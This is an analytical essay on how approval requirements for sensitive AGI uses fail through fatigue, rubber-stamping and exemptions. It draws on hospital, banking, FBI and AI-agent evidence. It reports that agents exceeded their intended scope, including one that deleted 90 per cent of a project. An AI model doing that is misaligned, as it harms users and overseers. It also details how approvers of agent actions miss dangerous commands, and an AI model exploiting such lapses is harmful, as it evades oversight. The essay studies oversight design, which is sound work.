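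Clinicians describe learning to distrust alerts and dismissing them out of habit. Biady and colleagues showed 20 doctors and pharmacists in Australia one hospital's 20 most frequent drug-interaction alerts. A hospital doctor said that warnings about standard anti-nausea drugs came up almost daily and that "we just click past". A pharmacist said that seeing "Major" on every alert made the interactions seem less important. A trigger list that labelled every request as a threat to the constitution could likewise lead key holders to take the requests less seriously.

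Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason.

Greater expertise does not reliably make people heed more warnings. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 per cent of drug alerts and doctors 0.2 per cent, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The researchers suggest that doctors' longer training in pharmacology may make them more willing to disregard the computer. Doctors may also have been right more often, but the study did not check this.

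### Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands

The clearest test of people who approve an AI system's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its AI agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software, and used to ask the user for permission before most actions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these decisions by default for many customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for the change.

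The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

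Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

That decline fits approval fatigue, but most of the misses need another explanation, because testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Turan's simulated reviewer, which caught everything until its capacity ran out, is a poor model of these testers. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", not understood the commands, or seen no reason to worry about a test environment. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either, since testers who worked through 50 prompts could have differed from those who met the dangerous command sooner.

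The results also cast doubt on the value of a second check when both checkers find the same cases hard. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, or 15 per cent, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5 per cent. If testers had been equally likely to catch a command in either group, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern for two programs, and here it appears with a person and a program.

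In Anthropic's data on actual use, users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent. Like the hospital override rate, the 97 per cent proves little alone, since most of the commands were probably safe. Many users also change their settings so that fewer prompts appear. The 39 per cent is not a detection rate either, because people also reject harmless plans when they want the work done differently. It does show that people who approve small steps almost automatically often reject a proposal when they can see all of it.

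The company had an interest in these results, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer whose database was in danger might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would make 13.6 per cent too generous. Even with the automated check, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

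### When people have fewer requests

A smaller experiment shows that people can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. People asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of those seven.

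This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the two tasks differed in almost every respect. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and nearly two in five prompts concerned an overreach. The overreaches were much milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some were matters of taste. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

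In the experiment, showing people fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. A second group saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had let eight harmless actions through. Although seven of those ten prompts concerned an overreach, this group blocked 54 per cent of them, a slightly smaller share than the people who saw all 18 did.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people whose approval was required for every action. Setting the rules might have made them feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Some of this group also joined later, without random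 assignment.

Yan's results do not contradict the model in which attention falls with load, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But they suggest that once the load is manageable, shortening a list further may not help unless something else makes the key holders check more carefully.

### What carries over to senior officials

None of these studies observed senior officials deciding on a few grave requests, so applying them to key holders takes some judgement.

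The effect of rarity probably carries over best to key holders. It appears in experts as well as novices and in real clinical work, and motivation reduces it without removing it. A key holder would also lack the feedback that helped in the laboratory. If she approves an order that later helps someone seize power, she may not learn of her mistake for months. Until then, every harmless approval will seem to confirm that her habits are sound. Distrust of alarms that are usually false should carry over too, because it is a reasonable response to experience and can develop even in people who are paying attention.

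The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is probably the finding that applies least to key holders, because Anthropic measured it within single sessions of rapid prompts. A key holder with the middle list's ten requests a day would take a week to reach 50, with nights off. She would also be deciding on written cases with reasons, which are more like Claude's plans than its individual commands. If the trigger list required a separate request for every technical step of a large operation, she would lose that advantage.

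High stakes should also help keep approvers attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise AI agents. The practitioners said they looked more closely when an action had serious consequences, but that their scrutiny also depended on trust and time pressure. These are self-reports, which tend to be flattering. For busy officials who trust their head of government, time pressure and trust would both work against the effect of high stakes.

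Dangerous requests to use AGI would be harder to spot than the commands Anthropic's testers missed, which were clearly dangerous and came with no justification. A leader planning to seize power would choose the wording of the request, give a plausible reason and pick when to submit it.

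## When a required signature becomes a formality

Fatigue is only one reason people approve requests without checking them. A key holder with a single request and plenty of time may still sign it unread. If two colleagues have already approved it, she may assume that they checked it. She may have doubts but not want to quarrel with the head of government over something that is probably harmless. Or she may want to protect herself, since the completed form will show that she followed the procedure if anything goes wrong.

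These motives would remain even with more rest and a shorter queue. Hospitals, banks and the FBI have all faced them, and in each case people could comply with a rule while doing little of the checking it was meant to ensure.

### Two nurses and one check

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. The second check is independent if the second nurse doesn't know what the first one found, and primed if the first nurse reveals the answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and naming the drug and amount, so the second only has to agree.

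Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety at Macquarie University in Australia, wants hospitals to stop requiring a second nurse to check medication doses. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) draws on her team's 2016 study at a Sydney children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the steps in a flow chart. Nurses double-checked 93.5 per cent of the 3,563, but only 36 doses, or 1 per cent, were checked independently. The other 3,296 checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

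An auditor who counted signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the rule, when they almost never checked in the way it required. The primed checks also had no clear benefit. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records, and found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. The count includes departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses, which partly explains why it is so high. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Since only 231 doses had no complete double check, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

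For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure of something and wanted an answer. If so, the exchange was quite different from a request for a signature. Nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways, which could partly explain the lower error rate.

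*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in England. Most medicines there needed an independent second check, but nurses completed very few. They did primed checks instead because the wards were short of people and time, and a primed check still produced the two signatures the rules required. The researchers call the practice "performative at best". Some nurses also thought the second check was pointless when they knew both the drug and the patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

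The rule's scope also affected how seriously nurses took it. A nurse could give a child a salbutamol inhaler alone, but needed a colleague if the inhaler had a plastic spacer attached. Nurses found such distinctions illogical but put up with them. When a medication safety officer asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines, the service immediately said no. Key holders could also come to see a trigger list as illogical and merely put up with it if they received requests because of it that none of them could see a reason to review.

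Even when two people do check the details, they can miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught while double-checking in practice emergencies, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, two nurses checked the faulty step and neither noticed the error.

Independent checks do better, though by less than might be expected. In a simulation that Westbrook's team published in March 2026, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes in pairs who had to check separately. Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and paired checks 77.7 per cent. If both members of a pair had worked as well as a single checker and made unrelated mistakes, they would have caught about 89 per cent. The second nurse therefore added about half of the expected gain.

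Part of the shortfall came from the first nurse in the pair. Psychologists call people's tendency to make less effort on a shared task social loafing. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure must describe each nurse's own performance, because pairs together caught more errors than single checkers did, an overall gain that her article leaves out. The benefit also depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years in the job, pairs caught 82.5 per cent of the planted errors and single checkers 63.2 per cent. Among newer nurses, pairs caught 67 per cent and single checkers 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

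Key holders would presumably be experienced, so the better result is the more relevant one. But the independent paired checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses told the researchers that busy wards could not manage them. Key holders with ten requests a day could each read the documents before hearing what the others thought, but with 200 a day they would face the same pressure as the nurses to let one person read and the rest agree. A broad list can thus lead even key holders who are still alert to rubber-stamp requests, so that several approvals rest on one person's review.

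### Whether fewer checks lead to more errors

Hospitals have relied on double-checking for decades with little evidence for it. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies, rated three as good, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. One of those three studies linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients.

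That doesn't show that the checks are useless. The good study that found no significant link was a simulation with just 43 pairs of nurses, in which 33 per cent of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of the single-check group. The two groups also handled different drugs, which could account for some of the gap. In an older trial on geriatric wards, which Koyama and colleagues rated as fair, double-checked doses had 2.12 errors per 1,000 and single-checked doses had 2.98. If that difference is real, the second nurse prevented one error in about 1,160 doses. Whether that was worth the nurse's time would depend on how serious the error was.

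The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, objected to the review's conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agreed that good studies were lacking but urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. Both sides could accept a shorter list of drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends directing the requirement at higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to meet it. It also points out that studies often count a documented second check as compliance without assessing whether it was independent.

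In *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) compared rates of error and harm before and after a children's unit at an American hospital stopped requiring double checks, except for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. The rates did not differ. Other changes in the unit over the same period could have affected the result, but it suggests that the mandatory checks had not been preventing many errors.

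Other studies suggest that double checks do help. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Nurses had missed doses on 4 per cent of prescriptions with a recorded double check (11 of 260) and 14 per cent of those without one (27 of 192). The paper calls this a 30 per cent reduction, but its ratio of 0.30 means that omissions were 70 per cent less common. The double check may have reminded nurses to give the drug, or nurses who had time to check and stamp a prescription may also have had time to give every dose.

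A survey of Italian neonatal units raises a more direct objection to short lists. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026) asked units how they checked medicines and how many medication errors they had in 2020. Of the 35 units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 that double-checked every drug. The odds of reporting that many errors were six times as high in the units with the narrower rule.

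The narrower rule may not have caused the difference, so this is not strong evidence for broad lists. If it had, the units with no double check at all should have done worst, but only nine of those 24 reported frequent errors. The survey counted only errors that units knew about and were willing to report, so a unit that looked harder for errors would seem more dangerous. Units with electronic error reporting had nearly five times the odds of reporting frequent errors, and units in northern Italy had more than 14 times the odds of those in the south and islands. The researchers tested each factor separately, so they could not tell whether the units with narrow rules were also the ones with better reporting.

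It is also unclear whether the checks came before the errors. The survey ran from January 2022 to May 2023 but covered errors in 2020, so some units may have introduced checks on high-risk drugs because they already knew they had a problem. In one place the paper presents the result as a sign that targeted checks detect more errors, and in another as support for checking more thoroughly.

A trial that assigned the rule to some wards and not others would give a better answer. Halligan (2025) outlines a five-year British programme that began in January 2025 and is due to end with such a trial of single-checking and an analysis of its costs.

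### Reports that protect the bank

A nurse who signs to satisfy a rule approves too much. People who fear punishment for staying silent can make the opposite mistake and raise alarms they do not believe in. American banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect a transaction involves crime, or risk heavy fines. Előd Takáts, an economist, studied the effect of those fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

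In Takáts's model, a bank can see how suspicious a transaction looks but cannot fully convey this to the government. The bank decides which transactions to report, and investigators use the reports to choose their targets. The government can fine the bank for laundering it failed to report, but there is no comparable penalty for reporting too much.

A simplified version shows why the fines can backfire. Let q be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, F the fine the bank expects if it fails to report one that is, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank protects itself by reporting whenever

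q × F > c

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions. A hundred look suspicious, and one in ten of those is laundering, compared with one in 1,000 of the other 9,900. A report costs $100 to file. If the expected fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 per cent chance of being laundering, so it reports only the suspicious hundred. Investigators who check all of them will find about ten cases.

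Now suppose the government raises the expected fine to $200,000. The threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, and the bank protects itself completely by reporting all 10,000 transactions. The reports now include every case of laundering, about 20 in all, but investigators can no longer use them to decide where to look. If they can still examine only 100 transactions, chosen at random, they have about a one-in-five chance of finding a case.

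Takáts argued that the United States fitted this pattern, because reports rose rapidly without a matching rise in money-laundering prosecutions. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,900 would bring the threshold back to 1 per cent.

By the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network was receiving about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports a year, or some 12,600 a day. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 such reports in 2017. Among the banks that tracked whether law enforcement followed up on their reports, the median follow-up rate was about 4 per cent.

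The 4 per cent figure is probably too low, because the banks wanted lighter rules and investigators do not have to tell a bank when they use its report. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service reported in early 2025 that the main subject appeared in a filing under the bank reporting laws in about 87 per cent of the cases it had recommended for prosecution over three years. That figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and it does not show that a filing started the case or changed its outcome. Still, investigators can search old reports by name, which Takáts's model does not capture, so a report that prompted no action when it was filed may be useful years later.

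In an AGI project, the staff who decide whether a trigger covers a request could be in the bank's position. If they face punishment for failing to send a dangerous request to the key holders but not for sending a harmless one, they will send whatever they are unsure about. Even with a moderate list of triggers, the key holders would then have the workload of a broad one.

Penalties for key holders could also fail to encourage them to find out whether a request is dangerous. A key holder who faces ruin for approving one dangerous use, but no criticism for refusing a hundred harmless ones, has good reason to refuse almost everything. If the rules excuse her as long as the file is complete, she will make sure of that but have little reason to look further.

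### Signing for the contents of a file

At the FBI, a signature was supposed to certify that someone had checked the facts in a surveillance application. To monitor a person in the United States under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the bureau must apply to a special court, which usually hears only from the government. Since 2001, rules known as the Woods Procedures have required agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. The agent and a supervisor sign to confirm that the file contains this support.

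In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. To see whether the problem was wider, the Inspector General's auditors then selected 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. They reported their first findings in a March 2020 memorandum to the FBI's director. The bureau could not find the files for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst one.

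The bureau and the Justice Department had been doing their own accuracy reviews and had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. But FBI headquarters had not used the results to judge whether the procedure as a whole was working, and field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine.

The Inspector General published a full audit in September 2021. By then, the government had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. The auditors found more than 200 further instances in which a file did not adequately support a statement. They also found missing or incomplete files for around 180 of the more than 7,000 applications authorised between January 2015 and March 2020.

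These findings are stronger evidence of a problem with the signatures than with the surveillance itself. Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date, and officials later found support for some of the statements elsewhere. The auditors also did not choose the 29 applications at random, so their error rate may not hold for all 7,000. But in every application the auditors could check, agents and supervisors had certified that the file contained support that was not there.

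The audits do not show why each supervisor signed, but supervisors had obvious reasons to sign without checking carefully. Checking a file line by line could take hours, and sending it back would delay an investigation that colleagues considered urgent. A careless signature seldom had consequences, because the person under surveillance would almost never see the application. The supervisor also had an agent's word that everything was in order, much as the second nurse has the first nurse's.

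A key holder who refuses a head of government would face worse consequences, and a broad list makes refusal harder to justify. In the invented example, suppose she refused because of a vague worry, no better founded than the average. For each time she was right, she would be wrong 50 times with the middle list and 800 times with the broad one. Each mistake would annoy the leader and reduce her credibility. She may sensibly decide to save her refusals for flagrant cases, and a leader planning to seize power would try to avoid sending her any.

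### What a careless signature is still worth

Defenders of a required signature can reply that it does some good even if the signer checks nothing. It leaves a record of who approved the request, and it gives someone outside the leader's office advance notice and a chance to refuse. A key holder who has approved hundreds of routine requests might still refuse one that asked the system to plan the arrest of opposition leaders. The South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 had presumably obeyed routine ones for years.

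Auditors could count the unsupported statements in the FBI's applications years later because the procedure had required a file for each application and a signature from the people responsible for it. But the record was little help where files were missing, and the 390 problems that internal reviewers had already found led to little change until an outside body took an interest. A record is worth having if the leader cannot alter or delete it and somebody independent will read it in time to act. It would protect better against a leader who used the system to spy on journalists for a year than against one who used it to take over the army in a night, because after a takeover there might be no inspector general to read the file.

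Software could keep such a log without any key holder. A signer adds a witness, and several witnesses can be valuable even if each is careless. Suppose five key holders each glance at a request and have a 10 per cent chance of noticing that it is dangerous. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance that enough of them notice and refuse for the request to be blocked is less than 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one notices is 41 per cent. Both figures assume independent judgement, and the second would be lower if the same disguises fooled everyone. One worried key holder cannot block the request, but she could alert a court or the legislature if the rules, including those on secrecy, allowed it and the work had not yet begun.

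The signature can also do harm by making other people less careful. Suppose a single key holder catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and the project adds a second who catches only 10 per cent. If the first stays as careful and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will catch 82 per cent. If the first's rate falls below about 78 per cent, the pair will catch fewer than she did alone. A fall of one-tenth, the size that Westbrook gives for nurses in pairs, would lower her rate to 72 per cent and the pair's to about 75 per cent.

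A signature that nobody expects to involve a check can be worth a minute of an official's time if it creates a witness who is free to speak and if everyone else works as they would without it. But once the project counts that signature as one of the required approvals, the other approvers have a reason to check less carefully, and the leader can point to several approvals when perhaps only one person read the request.

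## How broad lists create pressure for exemptions

A key holder who refuses to sign without checking causes a different problem, a backlog. On the broad list in the invented example, she receives about 200 requests every working day. At 20 minutes each, she finishes 24 in eight hours and leaves 176. After a month of 20 working days, more than 3,500 requests are waiting, and clearing them would take her about seven more months even if no new ones arrived. Among them is the health ministry's request to let its model discuss lethal doses with poison-control doctors.

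Offices waiting for approval will look for ways to avoid it. Some will complain to their ministers. Others may split a job into pieces too small to match a trigger, describe it in words that no trigger covers, or go back to an older system that the list doesn't cover. Eventually somebody with authority over the list grants an exemption, which is a rule, waiver or setting that frees a use from a trigger that would otherwise cover it. The first exemption may be sensible, but it gives the next office a precedent. As exemptions accumulate, fewer uses need several people's approval, even though the written list is no shorter.

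### A long list with exemptions and a short list without them

Suppose exemptions cut the harmless requests on the broad list from 4,000 a month to 200, the same number as on the middle list. The key holder again has time to read the requests, and she refuses 80 per cent of the dangerous ones she sees. The number of dangerous requests she stops depends on which requests the exemptions removed.

| List in force | Dangerous requests sent | Dangerous uses stopped |
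|---|---|---|
| Broad, no exemptions | 5 | 0.75 |
| Broad, exemptions only for harmless uses | 5 | 4 |
| Broad, exemptions granted without regard to danger | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Middle, no exemptions | 4 | 3.2 |

If officials grant exemptions for convenience alone, the exemptions remove 95 per cent of the dangerous requests as well as 95 per cent of the harmless ones. The rested key holder then stops fewer dangerous uses than the exhausted one did. To match the middle list, the exemptions would have to remove nearly all the harmless requests and leave four of the five dangerous ones. Writing the middle list takes the same sorting, but the writers can consider all the uses together and nobody is waiting for an answer.

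A head of government's office can get an exemption more easily than a health ministry can because it has more influence. But the key holders most need to see that office's requests. If it is exempt, the approval requirement won't stop any dangerous use that comes from it, however long the list is.

Exemptions are also harder to see than omissions from a short list. A legislature that adopts a short list knows which uses it left out and can ask for logs or court oversight of them. If waivers and software settings create the same gaps, legislators may still believe that the key holders review those uses, and so see no need for other safeguards.

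A long list with exemptions does have the advantage that a new kind of use stays covered until somebody exempts it. Such a list could be the better choice if every exemption were public and temporary, and the office that benefited from an exemption had no part in granting it.

### Costly rules and leaders who want to remove them

Forethought warns that overly cautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeker to remove. That warning applies to the whole list as well as to single triggers. Forethought's report on coups accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that they are harder to remove when they are well established, well justified and easy to work under. It also calls for research into security measures that cause little friction. A footnote to Forethought's post on policy ideas adds that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy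 survives foreign competition", so its author prefers safeguards that do little to limit what the government can do with AI.

A burdensome list is easier to remove partly because honest people want to remove it too. Suppose one leader in 100 wants to seize power and is certain to try to abolish the list. If the list is so slow that half of all honest leaders would also try to abolish it, the chance that a leader who tries is dangerous is only 2 per cent. That chance rises to about one in three if the list is light enough that only one honest leader in 50 would try. A court or a legislature could then reasonably treat the attempt as a warning sign.

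Forethought supports its warning with reasoning rather than data. A leader who can already ignore the courts needs no excuse. Forethought also notes that one person acting alone can't remove some safeguards, including government oversight. A legislature could write a burdensome trigger list into law and make it hard to abolish, but officials might still weaken it with exemptions if the law allowed them.

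### Programmers who switch the prompts off

The best measurements of people exempting themselves come from Claude Code, where users can write an "allow-rule" that lets a type of command run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

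Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The company regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or send passwords to a stranger. Its announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule had in effect exempted everything; if they cover only those who had written a rule, about a quarter of active users had done so.

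These figures don't prove that the number of prompts caused the exemptions. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" only once counts towards the 62 per cent, and a programmer working on an isolated test machine may lose nothing by turning prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of why users stop requiring approval. It examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. Some tools confine an agent's commands to a closed-off part of the computer and, when a command fails there, offer to run it outside. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the confinement off.

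One programmer in these reports turned off a protection against deleting files so that an agent could clear out duplicates. This exemption also covered other files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm and of security flaws, so their numbers don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm. They also found harm where the rules were loose from the start. Agents that were allowed to write anywhere in a project overwrote files containing passwords and discarded unsaved work.

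An AGI project could still copy how Anthropic's automated check treats exemptions. While the check is running, it suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, but narrower rules still apply. The project could likewise refuse to honour an exemption that covered a whole office or every use of a general-purpose tool. In Claude Code, a programmer can grant her own exemption in seconds, but an AGI project could require the key holders who approve a use to approve any exemption for it as well, although a long queue of requests would give them their own reason to say yes.

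### Cyber operations and delegated authority

American military hackers once needed wide agreement before they could attack a foreign network. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in October 2012, required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Other departments could also object to proposals during a review. They had good reasons to want that chance, because an attack can expose a spy's access to the same network or anger the country where the computers are.

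Military officials and members of Congress complained that the process was too slow and let one reluctant agency hold up an operation. In August 2018, Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The secretary could then act within those limits without taking each operation through the full review.

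Operations seem to have become easier to approve. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command blocked the internet access of a Russian company known for online propaganda, according to a 2019 Washington Post report. The head of the command later told the Senate that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. The government has not published a comparable count for the years under the old directive, so outsiders can't measure the increase. They also can't tell whether the fuller review would have stopped a mistake, because failed operations are usually as secret as successful ones.

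This replaced the rule rather than slowly adding exemptions to it, and officials could at least know which rule applied. But the White House kept the memorandum from Congress for more than a year, so legislators could not look up which attacks still needed the president's approval.

### Waivers for high-impact AI

The American government's rules for civilian uses of AI include a way to get an exemption. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies until April 2026 to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train the staff who oversee it and give people a way to appeal. These safeguards are not multi-key control, but they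 take time in much the same way.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

A use can also avoid the safeguards without a waiver. The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact, but the chief AI officer may determine that a particular system is not, and then the safeguards don't apply to it. A deadline extension would also exempt a system while the extension lasted. To work out which safeguards are in force, an auditor would need to count determinations and extensions as well as waivers, and to know how many systems each agency runs.

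These exemptions are much better designed than a programmer's allow-rule, because each one covers a particular system and has a public reason on record. Their weakness is that the chief AI officer who grants them works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the White House has described that officer's role as an advocate for AI. The second ground for a waiver also gets easier to meet as more safeguards are required, since ten safeguards can impede an agency's work more than two can.

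### A dispute over two restrictions

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department suggests that a list's length is not the only source of pressure for exemptions. Officials may object to even a very short list.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that restricted how they could use them. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to drop those two. Anthropic refused, and the president told every federal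 agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that military decisions belonged to the department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

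The department mostly objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to WFMD, a local radio station, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

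The department also argued that Claude might fail when troops needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

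Michael has since disputed that there were only two restrictions. In a November 20 television interview, he said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The district court's account of the negotiations, which the court treats as undisputed, mentions only surveillance and autonomous warfare. Michael may have been describing earlier terms or reading the remaining ones broadly.

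Two courts reached different results because the department relied on two different laws. On August 27, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and struck down the designation made under the narrower law. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, whereas the narrower one requires an "adversary" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

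On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

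The dispute seriously weakens the idea that a short list will be left alone. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions, but this did not protect the last two. Those two also seem to have placed little burden on the department, since it said it wanted neither of the uses they ruled out. Forethought's advice to keep the burden of safeguards low would therefore not have protected them either.

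A trigger list might be easier to accept than these restrictions. Anthropic, a private company, wrote its own terms, and they gave the department no way to get approval for either use. A trigger would let a listed use go ahead once the key holders agreed, and the key holders could be public officials with statutory authority. Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's veto would not apply directly to such officials, although a leader who wanted sole command could object to anyone's veto.

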